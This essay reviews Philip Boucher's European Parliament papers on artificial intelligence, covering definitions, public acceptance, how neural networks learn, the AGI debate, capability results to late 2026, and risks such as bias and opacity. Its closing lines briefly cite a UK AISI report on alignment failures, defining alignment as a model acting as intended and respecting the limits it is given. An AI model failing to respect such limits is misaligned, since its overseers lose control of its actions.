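# Philip Boucher's European Parliament papers on artificial intelligence: how it works, its risks and the policy options

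## Philip Boucher, his papers for the Parliament and his approach to technology

Philip Boucher is a policy analyst who wrote three papers on artificial intelligence (AI) for the European Parliament: two short briefings in March 2019 and a longer study in June 2020. He explains to politicians and their staff how AI works, what good and harm it can do, and what they could do about it. He wrote the papers at the Scientific Foresight Unit of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department.

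Philip Boucher has a degree in artificial intelligence and a doctorate in innovation management and policy, according to the OECD's *Philip Boucher*, an undated biography that he supplied for a network of parliamentarians. It also lists postdoctoral posts at Manchester University, Nottingham University and the European Commission, the EU's executive. In *Artificial intelligence*, Boucher (2020) writes that he trained as an AI programmer in 2005, when students still learned to make a computer recognise a cat by writing rules for finding edges and comparing the outlines with templates.

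Since then, he has mostly researched controversial technologies. His doctoral thesis at Manchester Business School, *Technology and Controversy* (Boucher, 2010), used biofuels as its case study. *The role of controversy, regulation and engineering in UK biofuel development* (Boucher, 2012) found that the British debate about biofuels had narrowed to environmental issues, above all greenhouse gas emissions. *Mapping the ethical landscape of carbon capture and storage* (Boucher and Gough, 2012) examined the ethics of capturing and storing carbon dioxide. He then studied civil drones at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and his later views on AI and the public come almost unchanged from that work.

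### The three papers and their status

EPRS writes background papers for the Parliament's members and staff. Its Scientific Foresight Unit works for the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, a group of members from different committees. The unit also hosts a science media hub and a centre for AI, according to the OECD's *Marcus Scheuren*, a biography of the head of its secretariat. The panel's acronym, STOA, comes from an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment, which describes the work better because analysts set out options for politicians to choose from.

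According to the disclaimer at the front of the 2020 study, Boucher alone is responsible for its content, and its opinions do not represent an official position of the Parliament. The measures he lists are possibilities, not recommendations, though the five messages at the end of the study come close to advice.

The papers date from the years when the EU was working out what to do about AI. In February 2017 the Parliament asked for an update of the Union's legal framework on robotics and AI (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2018). STOA held a workshop that October, and Boucher and Lawrie (2017) reported on it in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, promising more work on the subject. Work on the first briefing ran from October 2018 to March 2019, going by the dates in *How artificial intelligence works*, a project page of EPTA, the network of European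 parliamentary technology assessment bodies. The briefings came out between the Parliament's request and the Commission's white paper on AI, a consultation document on possible policy published in February 2020. The study followed four months after the white paper. In *New STOA study on artificial intelligence*, an announcement of 26 June, Boucher (2020) called the study timely because the Commission had just closed its consultation and the Parliament had voted in favour of a special committee on AI.

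*How artificial intelligence works* (Boucher, 2019) covers the techniques, and its companion briefing, *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019), covers the benefits and problems. In the study, Boucher reworks both into chapters, often keeping the wording, and adds a long chapter of over 100 possible responses. He also adopts a formal definition of AI and supports his remarks on public opinion with survey figures.

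### One word for many technologies

Boucher uses the European Commission's definition of AI, from a communication of April 2018. It covers systems that "display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking action", at least partly autonomously, to achieve particular goals. He adopted it because it was accessible and typical, and because he saw no need for another definition.

The definition of AI doesn't specify a method, so it covers a rule-based program that calculates tax as well as one that has learned from scans to spot tumours. Even a thermostat, which Boucher counts among the uses of symbolic AI (programs that follow rules written by human experts), measures its surroundings, acts on its own and has a goal. Only the words "intelligent behaviour" could exclude it, and Boucher thinks intelligence is open to interpretation. Superintelligence, meaning AI with more general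 intelligence than typical humans, is imagined and so displays no behaviour. It counts as AI because people use the same word for products on the market, systems in the laboratory and speculative ideas.

In the 2019 briefing, Boucher contrasts tools that help doctors identify cancer with self-replicating robots that could enslave humanity centuries from now. Someone who calls AI dangerous and someone who calls it harmless may both be right, because they may be talking about different systems. He concludes that AI is at once high-risk, low-risk and everything in between, which in effect means that nobody can assess its risk without specifying which AI they mean.

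In the companion briefing, Boucher proposes tying each argument to a method, a context, a timeframe and a probability. The study suggests practical ways to do this. Speakers could replace "AI" with something like "machine learning tools for medical diagnostics" and mark future systems as speculative. Machine learning covers programs that improve by adjusting themselves, usually using data. Specialists could stop using the term "AI" among themselves, since they nearly always mean machine learning, while the general public keeps it. Boucher would also like less argument over whether a machine is intelligent, and more attention to its error rates, its impacts and who bears them. He is also wary of metaphors such as data being "the new oil", which captures data's value after refinement but misses that people can share, reuse and delete it.

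Boucher (2018) argues in *What if all technologies were inherently social?* that a stick, a string and a hook become a fishing rod because they are for fishing; without that use they are little more than a collection of materials. If that is right, naming a technique is not enough to identify a technology. His other example is biofuels, which could have been presented as a solution to problems of energy security, rural development or climate change. The climate framing prevailed, and people later argued even about changes in land use largely in terms of carbon emissions. The first description of a technology therefore influences which objections count later.

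Precision has limits, however, as a disagreement at STOA's own workshop shows. The computer scientist Peter Bentley argued that AI will never have the general intelligence to pose a significant threat to humanity. The statistician Olle Häggström argued that the chances of significant harm may be small but that the harm would be grave enough to require attention. Boucher and Lawrie report both views. Neither man seems to have been confused about terms. They disagreed about what AI might become, so better labels would clarify their disagreement but not resolve it. The label "speculative" even slightly favours Bentley's view, because it suggests things that may never happen.

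Facial recognition is a better example for the advice, and Boucher describes three uses of it in the study. Verification compares one face with one record, as in checking a passport or unlocking a phone. Identification compares faces, sometimes whole crowds, with a database, and several police forces use it to look for suspects and missing people. Classification sorts faces by age, gender or supposed emotional state, without needing to identify the person. Its possible uses include lie detection and billboards that respond to passers-by.

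The objections to these uses of facial recognition hardly overlap. People who object to identification worry that better software makes it harder to cross a square unnoticed. The objection to emotion reading is that it does not work. Boucher says it rests on a false idea, because nobody can deduce feelings from standard visual cues without understanding the context. More accurate matching would not fix that. Neither objection has much to do with unlocking a phone. A ban on "facial recognition" would therefore cover several different things, including phone locks, which makes little sense when few people object to them. A company that defends the technology by pointing to phones answers neither objection. Boucher overgeneralises a few lines later when he writes that merely knowing these technologies exist can have a chilling effect. That is plausible for cameras that pick people out of crowds,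 but hard to believe of a phone lock.

General-purpose models make the advice harder to apply, because people use a single system to draft letters, write software, interpret pictures and much else. Boucher was writing about tools that mostly did one job each, so the technique and the use went together. Now, unless the developer blocks such requests, a user can ask one model that accepts pictures whether two photographs show the same man (verification), who he is (identification) or whether he looks angry (classification).

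Naming the use still works for rules about use. A regulator can forbid employers to judge the moods of job applicants, whatever software they run. It works much less well for properties a model has before anyone picks a use for it, such as a bias from training that appears in every task, or an unintended ability to find security holes. For these, the specific term is the model's name and version, together with the tools it can operate. Any answer about whether a capability exists yet also needs a date. These problems don't justify going back to talking about "AI" in general, but they do weaken the fishing-rod argument. If its use is part of what a technology is, a general-purpose model is either many technologies or one unfinished one, yet people who worry about its safety have to treat it as a single thing.

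### Acceptance and acceptability

Boucher sees technology as political as well as social. In the 2018 paper he collects examples from five decades of scholarship. Bruno Latour described a car that enforces the law by beeping until its driver buckles up. Langdon Winner argued that the overpasses on Long Island were deliberately built too low for buses, to keep poor and black people off the roads. Boucher adds that such effects need not be so crass or deliberate. He reasons that if technologies carry values in this way, politicians have to consider early on which values a technology should carry, rather than wait for scientists to deliver it and then mitigate the harm.

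Officials and developers often start instead by asking how to get the public to accept new technology. In *What if we could design better technologies through dialogue?*, Boucher (2019) describes three common pictures of people who object. They are seen as luddites, who oppose all new technology, as NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), who are happy with the benefits as long as the installation goes elsewhere, or as people who have misunderstood. The first two pictures leave officials with little to do, but the third, which scholars call the knowledge deficit model, offers a remedy, since officials can always inform people. Boucher thinks this model especially attractive to those who expect opposition and are reluctant to change their plans.

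He considers the model inaccurate because opponents usually lack control over the outcome, not understanding. He also considers it ineffective because people who repeatedly hear the good news, with no mention of the problems, lose trust and become more firmly opposed.

Much of his own evidence comes from drones. In June 2013 a European steering group delivered a roadmap for bringing civil drones into normal airspace. Its members feared that citizens saw drones as "killing machines" and proposed to "give to the citizens a different vision". In *Domesticating the Drone*, Boucher (2014) pointed out that participants in the earlier consultations had welcomed civil drones partly because a civil market would help to pay for military ones, so the campaign would play down one of the reasons for the policy. He recommended making the technology acceptable to citizens instead of trying to get citizens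 to accept it.

In *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’*, Boucher (2015) examined whether citizens saw drones as killing machines. He held three two-hour discussion groups in Manchester and one in Milan in September 2014, each with around eight participants who did not know the subject beforehand. The facilitator gave them a definition and asked for first impressions. Military drones came up three times across the four groups at this stage, and no speaker criticised them directly. People talked instead about parcel deliveries, privacy, and a football match that ended in violence after somebody flew a political flag over the pitch. Over the whole session, they judged drones by the purpose of the flight and by who was behind it. Some thirty people cannot represent Europe, and Boucher does not claim that they do, but the steering group had made its assumption without any study of citizens'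 views.

A few of the British participants thought the spread of drones was inevitable, and that a few more cameras would hardly matter because they were already filmed everywhere. Boucher calls this acquiescence and applies the idea to AI. In the companion briefing, he observes that AI faces no substantial public opposition and offers two explanations. People may accept the drawbacks and benefits as they understand them. Or they may feel powerless, because AI reaches them through personal devices, businesses and public services, and gives protesters no target as obvious as a nuclear power station. If the second explanation is right, the lack of opposition does not show that people consent to AI.

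In the study, Boucher also cites figures from Eurobarometer, the Commission's opinion survey. In 2017, 61% of Europeans were positive about robotics and AI and 30% were negative, while 88% agreed that these technologies need careful management. If the same people answered both questions, at least 49% must have been positive and also in favour of careful management. That is at least four in five of the supporters, which makes it hard to divide the public into those who accept AI and those who reject it. Little more can be concluded from the figures, since hardly anyone would favour careless management. The survey also predates ChatGPT, the chatbot through which many people first used AI knowingly, by five years, so it is no guide to what Europeans think of current systems.

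Boucher instead proposes involving citizens at the start, while the design can still change, so that the technology can be made acceptable to them. In the dialogue paper he takes the practical measures from a STOA study of low-carbon energy. Dialogue should take place at all levels of development, and its results should have a tangible effect on the plans. Public trust in developers and regulators matters. Engagement should aim to improve technologies, not just to reduce opposition. In the 2020 study he also warns that consultations that have no effect can damage trust, and that one-sided information spoils the result, whether it covers only public services or dwells on speculative risks.

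Boucher's case against the deficit model is stronger than his case for public dialogue. The drone groups show that officials had guessed wrong about citizens, but not that designing a technology with citizens wins it more support. When he writes in the study that early engagement works best, he cites his own dialogue paper. He also hopes that dialogue will generate active public support, yet a dialogue that can really alter plans must sometimes end in refusal. He presumably does not regard every refusal as a failure, since in the companion briefing he allows for moratoriums, for instance on autonomous weapons. But he does not say who would decide that the citizens had refused, or what the developers would then have to give up.

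## How the papers explain AI, and what has changed since

In the 2019 briefing and chapter 2 of the 2020 study, Boucher explains the main AI techniques with almost no mathematics. Politicians need to know these techniques before they can name one instead of saying "AI". He sorts them into three waves: rules that experts write (symbolic AI), networks that learn from data (machine learning), and methods that may never exist. The order is only roughly chronological, since the ideas behind machine learning are as old as symbolic AI, which is still in use.

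### Rules and degrees of truth

In an expert system, the typical first-wave program, a specialist writes "if-then-else" rules and the computer follows them. People can see which rule produced an answer, and correct it or add an exception. This approach suits tax, where the law is already a set of rules and the inputs are mostly numbers, but not medicine, where a doctor's knowledge would fill millions of rules and keeps changing. Rule-based translation failed in a similar way, so developers turned to texts that human translators had produced, many of them at the European Parliament.

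An ordinary expert system also needs a yes-or-no answer to every question, such as whether a patient has a fever. It could count any temperature above 37 °C as a fever. With fuzzy logic, "this patient has a fever" gets a truth value between 0 and 1, which may depend on the patient's age and the time of day as well as their temperature. Suppose a patient scores 0.4 for fever and 0.9 for cough. A common fuzzy version of "and" takes the lower number, so "fever and cough" is true to degree 0.4, and a rule that depends on it takes effect only weakly.

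The 0.4 is the degree to which a case fits a category, not a probability. The doctor may know the temperature exactly and still call the case borderline. Boucher blurs this distinction in the briefing, where the number stands for how far patients "might have a certain illness", and again in the study's summary, where he writes of levels of confidence.

### Layers of neurons

In explaining the second wave, machine learning, Boucher concentrates on neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. When a network is used to recognise a cat, the input layer takes in a picture's pixels as numbers, one or more hidden layers transform them, and the output layer indicates whether the picture shows a cat. "Deep" learning uses networks with at least two hidden layers. Google's image classifiers had up to 30. Their first layers detected edges and corners, the middle ones detected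 shapes, and the last ones combined the shapes.

The briefing gives two examples of a neuron. One adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total is over 50, and 0 otherwise. The other multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Neither would work well in a deep network. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so a hundred layers of summing neurons can do no more than one layer. The on-off neuron's output usually stays the same when its inputs change slightly, so the standard training method lacks the information it needs to adjust the network. Modern neurons calculate a weighted sum and then apply a nonlinear function to it, such as one that replaces negative results with zero.

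Boucher also writes that three hidden layers may in theory be enough to solve any kind of problem. Mathematicians have proved that a network with just one hidden layer, if it is wide enough, can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs to any desired accuracy. But the layer may need to be impractically wide, and the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Engineers use more layers because a deep network can often do the same job with far fewer neurons.

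### How a network learns

Training with labelled data means reducing the error, the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. Boucher compares gradient descent, the usual method, to a hiker coming down a mountain in fog. The hiker can see one metre in each direction, steps where the ground falls most steeply, then looks again. Each position on the mountain stands for one possible setting of the network, and the altitude stands for the error at that setting.

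A network with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show the arithmetic. It multiplies its input by *w*. If the input is 2, the correct answer is 6 and *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. For any weight, the squared error is (2*w* − 6)², and calculus gives its slope, or gradient, as 8*w* − 24. At *w* = 1 the gradient is −16, so the error falls as the weight rises. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight.

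With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the error drops to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, the correct value. With a rate of 0.3, the weight jumps past 3 to 5.8 and the error rises to 31.36. Each further step increases the error, as it would with any rate above 0.25 in this example.

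Boucher presents the learning rate as a balance between speed and accuracy, comparing a low rate to a careful hiker and a high rate to one who runs blindly through the fog. He doesn't mention that a rate set too high can leave the model with more error than it had at the start.

The papers' account of how the hiker finds the way down is a more serious simplification. In both, the algorithm tries a few small changes, measures the error after each and keeps the best. The example above used a formula to calculate the slope instead. The difference hardly matters with one weight, but with a billion weights, testing each one separately would take a billion runs of the network for a single step. Back propagation calculates all the slopes in one forward pass and one backward pass that starts from the error at the output. Gradient descent then uses the slopes to change all the weights together. Neither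 paper explains this method, which makes very large networks possible.

The hiker can get stuck in a ditch, a "local optimum" where every small step leads up even though there is lower ground elsewhere. Boucher's remedy is to start again from different places. That works for small networks, but developers of the largest models can't afford to repeat the training many times. Ditches are probably also rarer than implied by the analogy. Boucher notes that the landscape has millions of dimensions, and the ground would have to rise in every one of them to form a ditch.

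A low error can also mislead, because a network may have memorised its training examples. Engineers keep some data back for testing, but even that is not always enough. Boucher mentions a program that did well on its data at telling wolves from dogs by checking for snow in the picture.

### Evolution and the engineer

Some training methods imitate evolution instead. In Boucher's example, 100 random networks play chess against each other. The engineer deletes the worst, combines layers from the better ones, adds random mutations and starts the next round. He writes that such networks improve without access to the rules, which is true, though somebody has to program the rules into the software that determines the winner. He cites a film about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, to illustrate the surprising strategies that can result. AlphaGo is a poor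 example of evolution because it learned by gradient descent, first from human games and then by playing against itself. The second stage was reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with feedback and which Boucher covers separately.

Boucher explains well how much people still decide. Engineers have to turn the problem into numbers (a chessboard, for example) and the output into a legal move, choose lawful and representative data, and set the number of layers, the learning rate or the rate of mutation. No formula gives the right choices. Engineers delegate some of them to machine learning, but he calls their role "irreplaceable" in designing the environment in which machines learn.

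### The speculative routes

For the third wave, Boucher lists systems that can explain their output and learn to recognise a new animal from two or three photographs, robots that help to build better robots and computers, quantum computing, simulated evolution on a huge scale, digital copies of the human brain, and machines with biological parts. All of these faced large technical barriers at the time, and he does not promise that any will be achieved.

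Boucher wrongly writes that a quantum computer can check a trillion combinations in a single operation. It can hold all of them in one combined state, but a measurement gives only one combination, at random, so measuring straight away would find the solution one time in a trillion. Grover's algorithm, the best possible method when there are no clues to where the solution lies, raises the odds of the right answer step by step. The number of steps is about 0.785 times the square root of the number of combinations, or about 785,000 for a trillion. An ordinary computer would need about 500 billion checks on average.

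### The argument that general AI needs a paradigm shift

Boucher's case against expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that behaves intelligently across a wide range of problems, comes at the end of chapter 2. It has four steps:

1. Current systems find statistical patterns and do not understand the world.
2. They need far more information to learn than people do.
3. Their abilities do not carry over well to other tasks.
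4. Rapid progress with the same methods would not remove these limits, so AGI needs one or more paradigm shifts.

Boucher uses word vectors as evidence on whether AI understands language. A word vector is a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. In a toy version with one number for royalty and one for sex, "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, −1), so king − man + woman gives (1, −1), which is "queen". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without such neat meanings, and the sum often works only if "king" itself is excluded as an answer. Boucher objects that a program that does this doesn't understand what a monarchy is or why anyone cares about it.

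Boucher is surely right about word vectors. But he also writes that the impression of understanding fades once the mechanism turns out to be "strictly procedural". By that standard, a brain wouldn't understand anything either if its neurons only follow the laws of chemistry and physics. A digital copy of a brain would certainly be procedural, yet Boucher leaves open whether one would be conscious. So we can't tell from the mechanism alone whether a system understands. It is also unclear why AGI should need understanding, because he defines AGI by behaviour. Under that definition, a lack of understanding only counts against AGI if it makes a system fail at some task.

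The claim about data is true, and later models support it even more strongly. Gajjar (2023) reports in *Artificial intelligence: An explainer*, written for the UK Parliament, that the model behind the first version of ChatGPT was trained on 300 billion words. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for twenty years would hear about 146 million, about 2,000 times fewer. But a system that learns inefficiently may still learn a great deal, and developers only have to train it once. The comparison also leaves out what people inherit from evolution.

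The chess programs and cat detectors of the time couldn't transfer their abilities to other tasks. But that may reflect how people trained those systems, each for one task, rather than a limit of neural networks. The argument then depends on its fourth step, which Boucher supports only by saying that most experts see fundamental limits in the current paradigm. He doesn't define a paradigm shift either.

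### Transformers and language models

Chapter 2 omits the transformer, the technique that would test this argument. Google researchers published this neural network in 2017, and it became the basis of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Weeks before the study came out, OpenAI presented GPT-3, an early large language model that could attempt many tasks from a few written examples.

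A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. For each token, the transformer scores how relevant the other tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. This process, called attention, gives "bank" different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan", whereas a word vector is the same in every context. The transformer repeats this process through many layers.

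The model is first trained to predict the next token. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and gradient descent reduces the error as in the example with one weight. Developers then train the model further on good answers, people's ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Boucher's chapter covers everything here except attention. He even describes predictive text on phones, which suggests "you?" after "how are", but he presents it as a simple gadget.

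### What the models can do by late 2026

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in eleven areas of theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need up to a day for one calculation, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

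This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI works only in niches. It is weaker evidence of how far abilities carry over to something new, because most of the problems involve adapting a known method. Astra still solved 46 without web search, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that models have memorised much of the literature. Two weaker models, but not Astra, applied formulas for five dimensions unchanged to a problem in four, a mistake Boucher might have predicted.

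AI's results in mathematics are stronger evidence of originality. AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which had a million-dollar prize. Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence near?"), argue that the mathematical results of summer 2026 were less novel than they looked. Some of the methods may well have been familiar, but the answers were new, since the problems had been open. Boucher's remark that AI lacks the creativity that is routine for humans now needs at least a definition of creativity.

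METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

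AI models do less well at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, and METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. The physicists Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents choose dull problems and rarely switch to an easier, equally interesting question when they get stuck, but the physicists have not measured this.

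Results inside companies are uneven too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs the company's models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own work, at an 80% success rate. A long horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that a company can hand AI any job of the same length.

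The third step of Boucher's argument has failed as he stated it, since one model now does physics, mathematics and programming. The fourth is harder to judge because it depends on whether the transformer was a paradigm shift. If it was, he was right that AI needed one, but it had already happened when he wrote. If it wasn't, the second wave has gone much further than he thought it could. It is unclear whether more of the same training will close the gap in judgement, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research question is good.

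Whether the models understand anything is also still disputed. If understanding means being able to adapt an idea correctly to a new case, the best models often do this, but not always. If it means knowing what it is like to have cancer, a physics test is no evidence either way. Boucher warns that it can be dangerous to assume a machine understands because it behaves as though it does. This warning applies whether or not the models understand, because a model can solve a research problem and still state a falsehood fluently in the next reply.

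### When AGI might arrive

Boucher expected AGI to remain speculative "for many years to come". In a footnote he cites a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2045 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey defined this as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Boucher adds that some people thought Bostrom too optimistic about the speed of progress. But he also notes that Bostrom had expected a machine to take a decade to beat the world champion at Go, and it took three years.

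Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a narrower but more demanding milestone, and a much earlier date. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. With such an AI, engineers would no longer be irreplaceable, as they are in Boucher's account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives a slightly later target, an automated researcher by March 2028, and describes the company's existing system as an "intern" for well-defined tasks, with people still setting the priorities.

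Müller and Bostrom surveyed many experts, while six people wrote the November 2026 forecast quickly and warned that it might contain errors. That forecast relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The 2027 date could easily be wrong, but even if it is wrong by ten years, an automated AI researcher would arrive well before the survey's even-odds date of 2045, although automating AI research is not the same as doing most human jobs.

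## The risks the papers identify, present and speculative

In chapter 3 of the 2020 study, Boucher describes what can go wrong with AI. His list of present challenges starts with underuse (missing benefits that AI could bring) and ends with overuse (applying AI where it is unsuited or does harm). A separate part of the chapter covers the risks of forms of AI that may never exist.

### Too little AI and too much

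Underuse of AI can be inadvertent or deliberate. A government that spends heavily on a research programme with no results underuses AI inadvertently, since the money could have achieved more elsewhere. A government that keeps AI out of its courts underuses it deliberately. This may prevent mistakes and win people's trust, or it may waste an opportunity because the fears were unfounded. Boucher admits that even in hindsight it isn't always clear which decisions led to underuse or what was lost as a result.

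The categories of inadvertent and deliberate underuse overlap. In the study, Boucher gives Europe's strong data protection culture as a possible cause of inadvertent underuse, but in the companion briefing he counts restrictions on sharing medical records as deliberate underuse. Europeans chose both kinds of protection on purpose, so the difference can only be whether they had AI in mind.

Overuse also takes two forms. One is using AI for tasks it doesn't suit, such as predicting how one person will fare in a job or providing real companionship. Boucher mentions software that scores job applicants on their speech patterns and facial movements in videos. The other is becoming dependent on AI for tasks it does well. People who work with a usually reliable system start to trust it automatically. In experiments, some reversed their own correct decisions to agree with a system's wrong advice,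 an effect known as automation bias. People who depend on AI also get less practice at doing the work themselves.

In the briefing, Boucher illustrates dependence with flight AF447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. The pilots had relied heavily on automated controls and couldn't take over smoothly when the controls malfunctioned. That sounds more like lost skill than automation bias, because the pilots struggled to take over from the machine rather than deferring to it. Telling people to be sceptical of a machine may reduce automation bias, but it won't help anyone who can no longer do the job without one. Both problems can get worse as the machine improves, since its supervisors get fewer chances to catch a mistake.

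Even a very accurate tool can be a poor choice. Boucher writes that a tool for spotting suspects in busy public places would produce dozens of false alarms a day even if it were 99.99% accurate. He gives no calculation, but suppose cameras scan 500,000 faces in a day, 10 of them belong to suspects, and the tool is wrong about one face in 10,000, whether or not the person is a suspect. It would almost certainly flag all 10 suspects, along with about 50 of the other 499,990 people, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

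This happens because suspects are so rare. A tool that never raised an alarm would be wrong only about the 10 suspects, so it would be 99.998% accurate, which is more accurate than the tool that finds them. The police would do better to ask how many alarms are false and how many suspects the tool misses.

They also need to know how much harm a mistake does. Google reported in 2015 that Gmail put 0.05% of wanted emails in the junk folder. That is five times the error rate in the example, but it takes seconds to retrieve an email. Officers with automation bias might detain all 60 people. If they check each alarm properly, 50 brief mistakes may be acceptable for the sake of finding 10 suspects, although that won't satisfy people who object to the scanning itself.

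### Four kinds of opacity

An officer can compare a face with a photograph, but few AI decisions are so easy to check. Boucher describes four transparency challenges:

- Machine learning systems reach decisions through millions of calculations, which even experts often can't translate into reasons.
- Companies and political campaigns hide information on purpose. A shop can estimate the most that each customer would pay, set a high shelf price and send out personal discounts, so that nobody sees what others pay. A campaign can send different promises to different voters.
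- People may not know whether they are dealing with a machine, for instance in an online chat or when they apply for a loan. Some firms do the reverse and pass off human work as AI.
- Developers and governments may not disclose everything they expect the technology to lead to. They may promote its medical uses, for example, and leave out surveillance and weapons.

These problems have different causes, so solving one may not solve the others. If the shop published its pricing software, the secrecy would end, but a customer might still not know why she paid more. The shop could also keep a pricing rule secret even if it were simple and easy to explain. Telling customers that a machine sets the prices would solve neither problem.

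In the briefing, Boucher says developers keep quiet about expected outcomes for strategic reasons. In the study, he adds that outcomes are highly uncertain, so even honest developers would struggle to disclose them all. This account is fairer to developers, but it also gives less honest ones an excuse to withhold what they do expect.

He connects all four to informed consent, because people can't really agree to something they don't understand. Facebook once showed some users positive content and others negative content to test whether it could influence their emotions, and found that it could. The users didn't know they were in an experiment, so a clear explanation of the algorithm would have come too late for them to consent.

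Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with machine learning, cause similar uncertainty about what is real. Boucher points out that they also help people caught on genuine video, who can now dismiss it as a forgery.

### How algorithms inherit bias

Opacity does more harm when a decision is unfair, because the victims can't find out what went wrong. Boucher argues that algorithms are never objective. A system for selecting job applicants typically learns from earlier human decisions. If those decisions were biased, the system learns to repeat the bias, because they are the "correct" answers in its data. Deleting ethnicity from the data doesn't solve this, because the system can use proxies for it, such as postcodes, schools and languages.

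An invented example shows how a proxy works. A firm receives 100 applications from each of two equally qualified groups, A and B, and hires 60 people from A but only 30 from B. In group A, 20 applicants live in the north of the city and 80 in the south. In group B, 80 live in the north and 20 in the south. If location made no difference to hiring within each group, the firm hired 36 of the 100 northern applicants and 54 of the 100 southern ones.

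Now a program trained on these decisions, with only the postcodes as input, accepts anyone with a better than even chance of being hired. It accepts everyone from the south and no one from the north, or 80 people from A and 20 from B. The gap between the groups doubles from 30 percentage points to 60, although the program had no data on ethnicity.

AI can be biased even when it does not copy prejudiced decisions. Hand-written rules that score applicants on experience may penalise women who took maternity leave. Face and voice recognition work best for white men, probably because the training data contains too few examples of other people, and more balanced data could reduce this bias.

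Boucher goes too far when he calls all algorithms subjective. A cancer detector can learn from biopsy results instead of doctors' opinions. It may still work badly for some patients, but doctors can measure its errors against biopsy results. Records of reoffending are less reliable, since they show only the people the police caught. His argument is strongest for hiring, where the data often has no measure of a good candidate except an earlier recruiter's decision.

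Boucher accepts that people are also biased and hard to understand, but gives two reasons for holding software to a higher standard. First, software can repeat a bias across a huge number of decisions, which hardly matters for film recommendations but matters a great deal in criminal trials and hiring. Second, society has courts and social norms to deal with human bias, but doesn't always have equivalent safeguards for algorithms. He also lists lie detectors among the safeguards against human bias, which is odd because he doubts that machines can read emotions.

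Using the same program widely can make its bias more harmful but also easier to detect and correct. If many employers buy the same biased program, it can shut the same people out of all those firms, whereas someone rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere. But an auditor can test the program with thousands of applications that differ only in the name, and its developer can correct it for every employer at once, which nobody can do with thousands of recruiters. The lack of safeguards is a reason to create them, not a permanent argument for human judgement. Once they exist, the choice should depend on whether the person or the program is less biased at a particular task. Human judgement isn't always sound, and machine learning has helped to reveal that birthdays, weather and sports results influence judges' decisions.

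AI can also spread its benefits and burdens unevenly even when no decision is biased. A popular service collects more data, improves and attracts more users. People who leave a social network lose their contacts there. Workers on digital platforms often have no sick pay and can't see the data or algorithms that control their work. Boucher adds that civilian and military AI can't be completely separated, because software that helps a drone avoid collisions can also help it find a target.

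### Two meanings of alignment

Boucher uses "value alignment" to mean that a technology fits the values that society broadly holds, such as privacy and non-discrimination. Developers can write those values into the rules of symbolic AI, or try to instil them in machine learning through the choice of training data. The risk is that the values become locked in, because they are hard to change once people have invested in a technology and built their habits around it. People in 2120 may find AI with our values as unacceptable as we would find AI with the values of the 1920s. Boucher still wants developers to build in present values, as long as later generations can revise them, although a system whose values are easy to revise is also easier to corrupt.

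AI researchers often use "alignment" to mean something else. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it is given.

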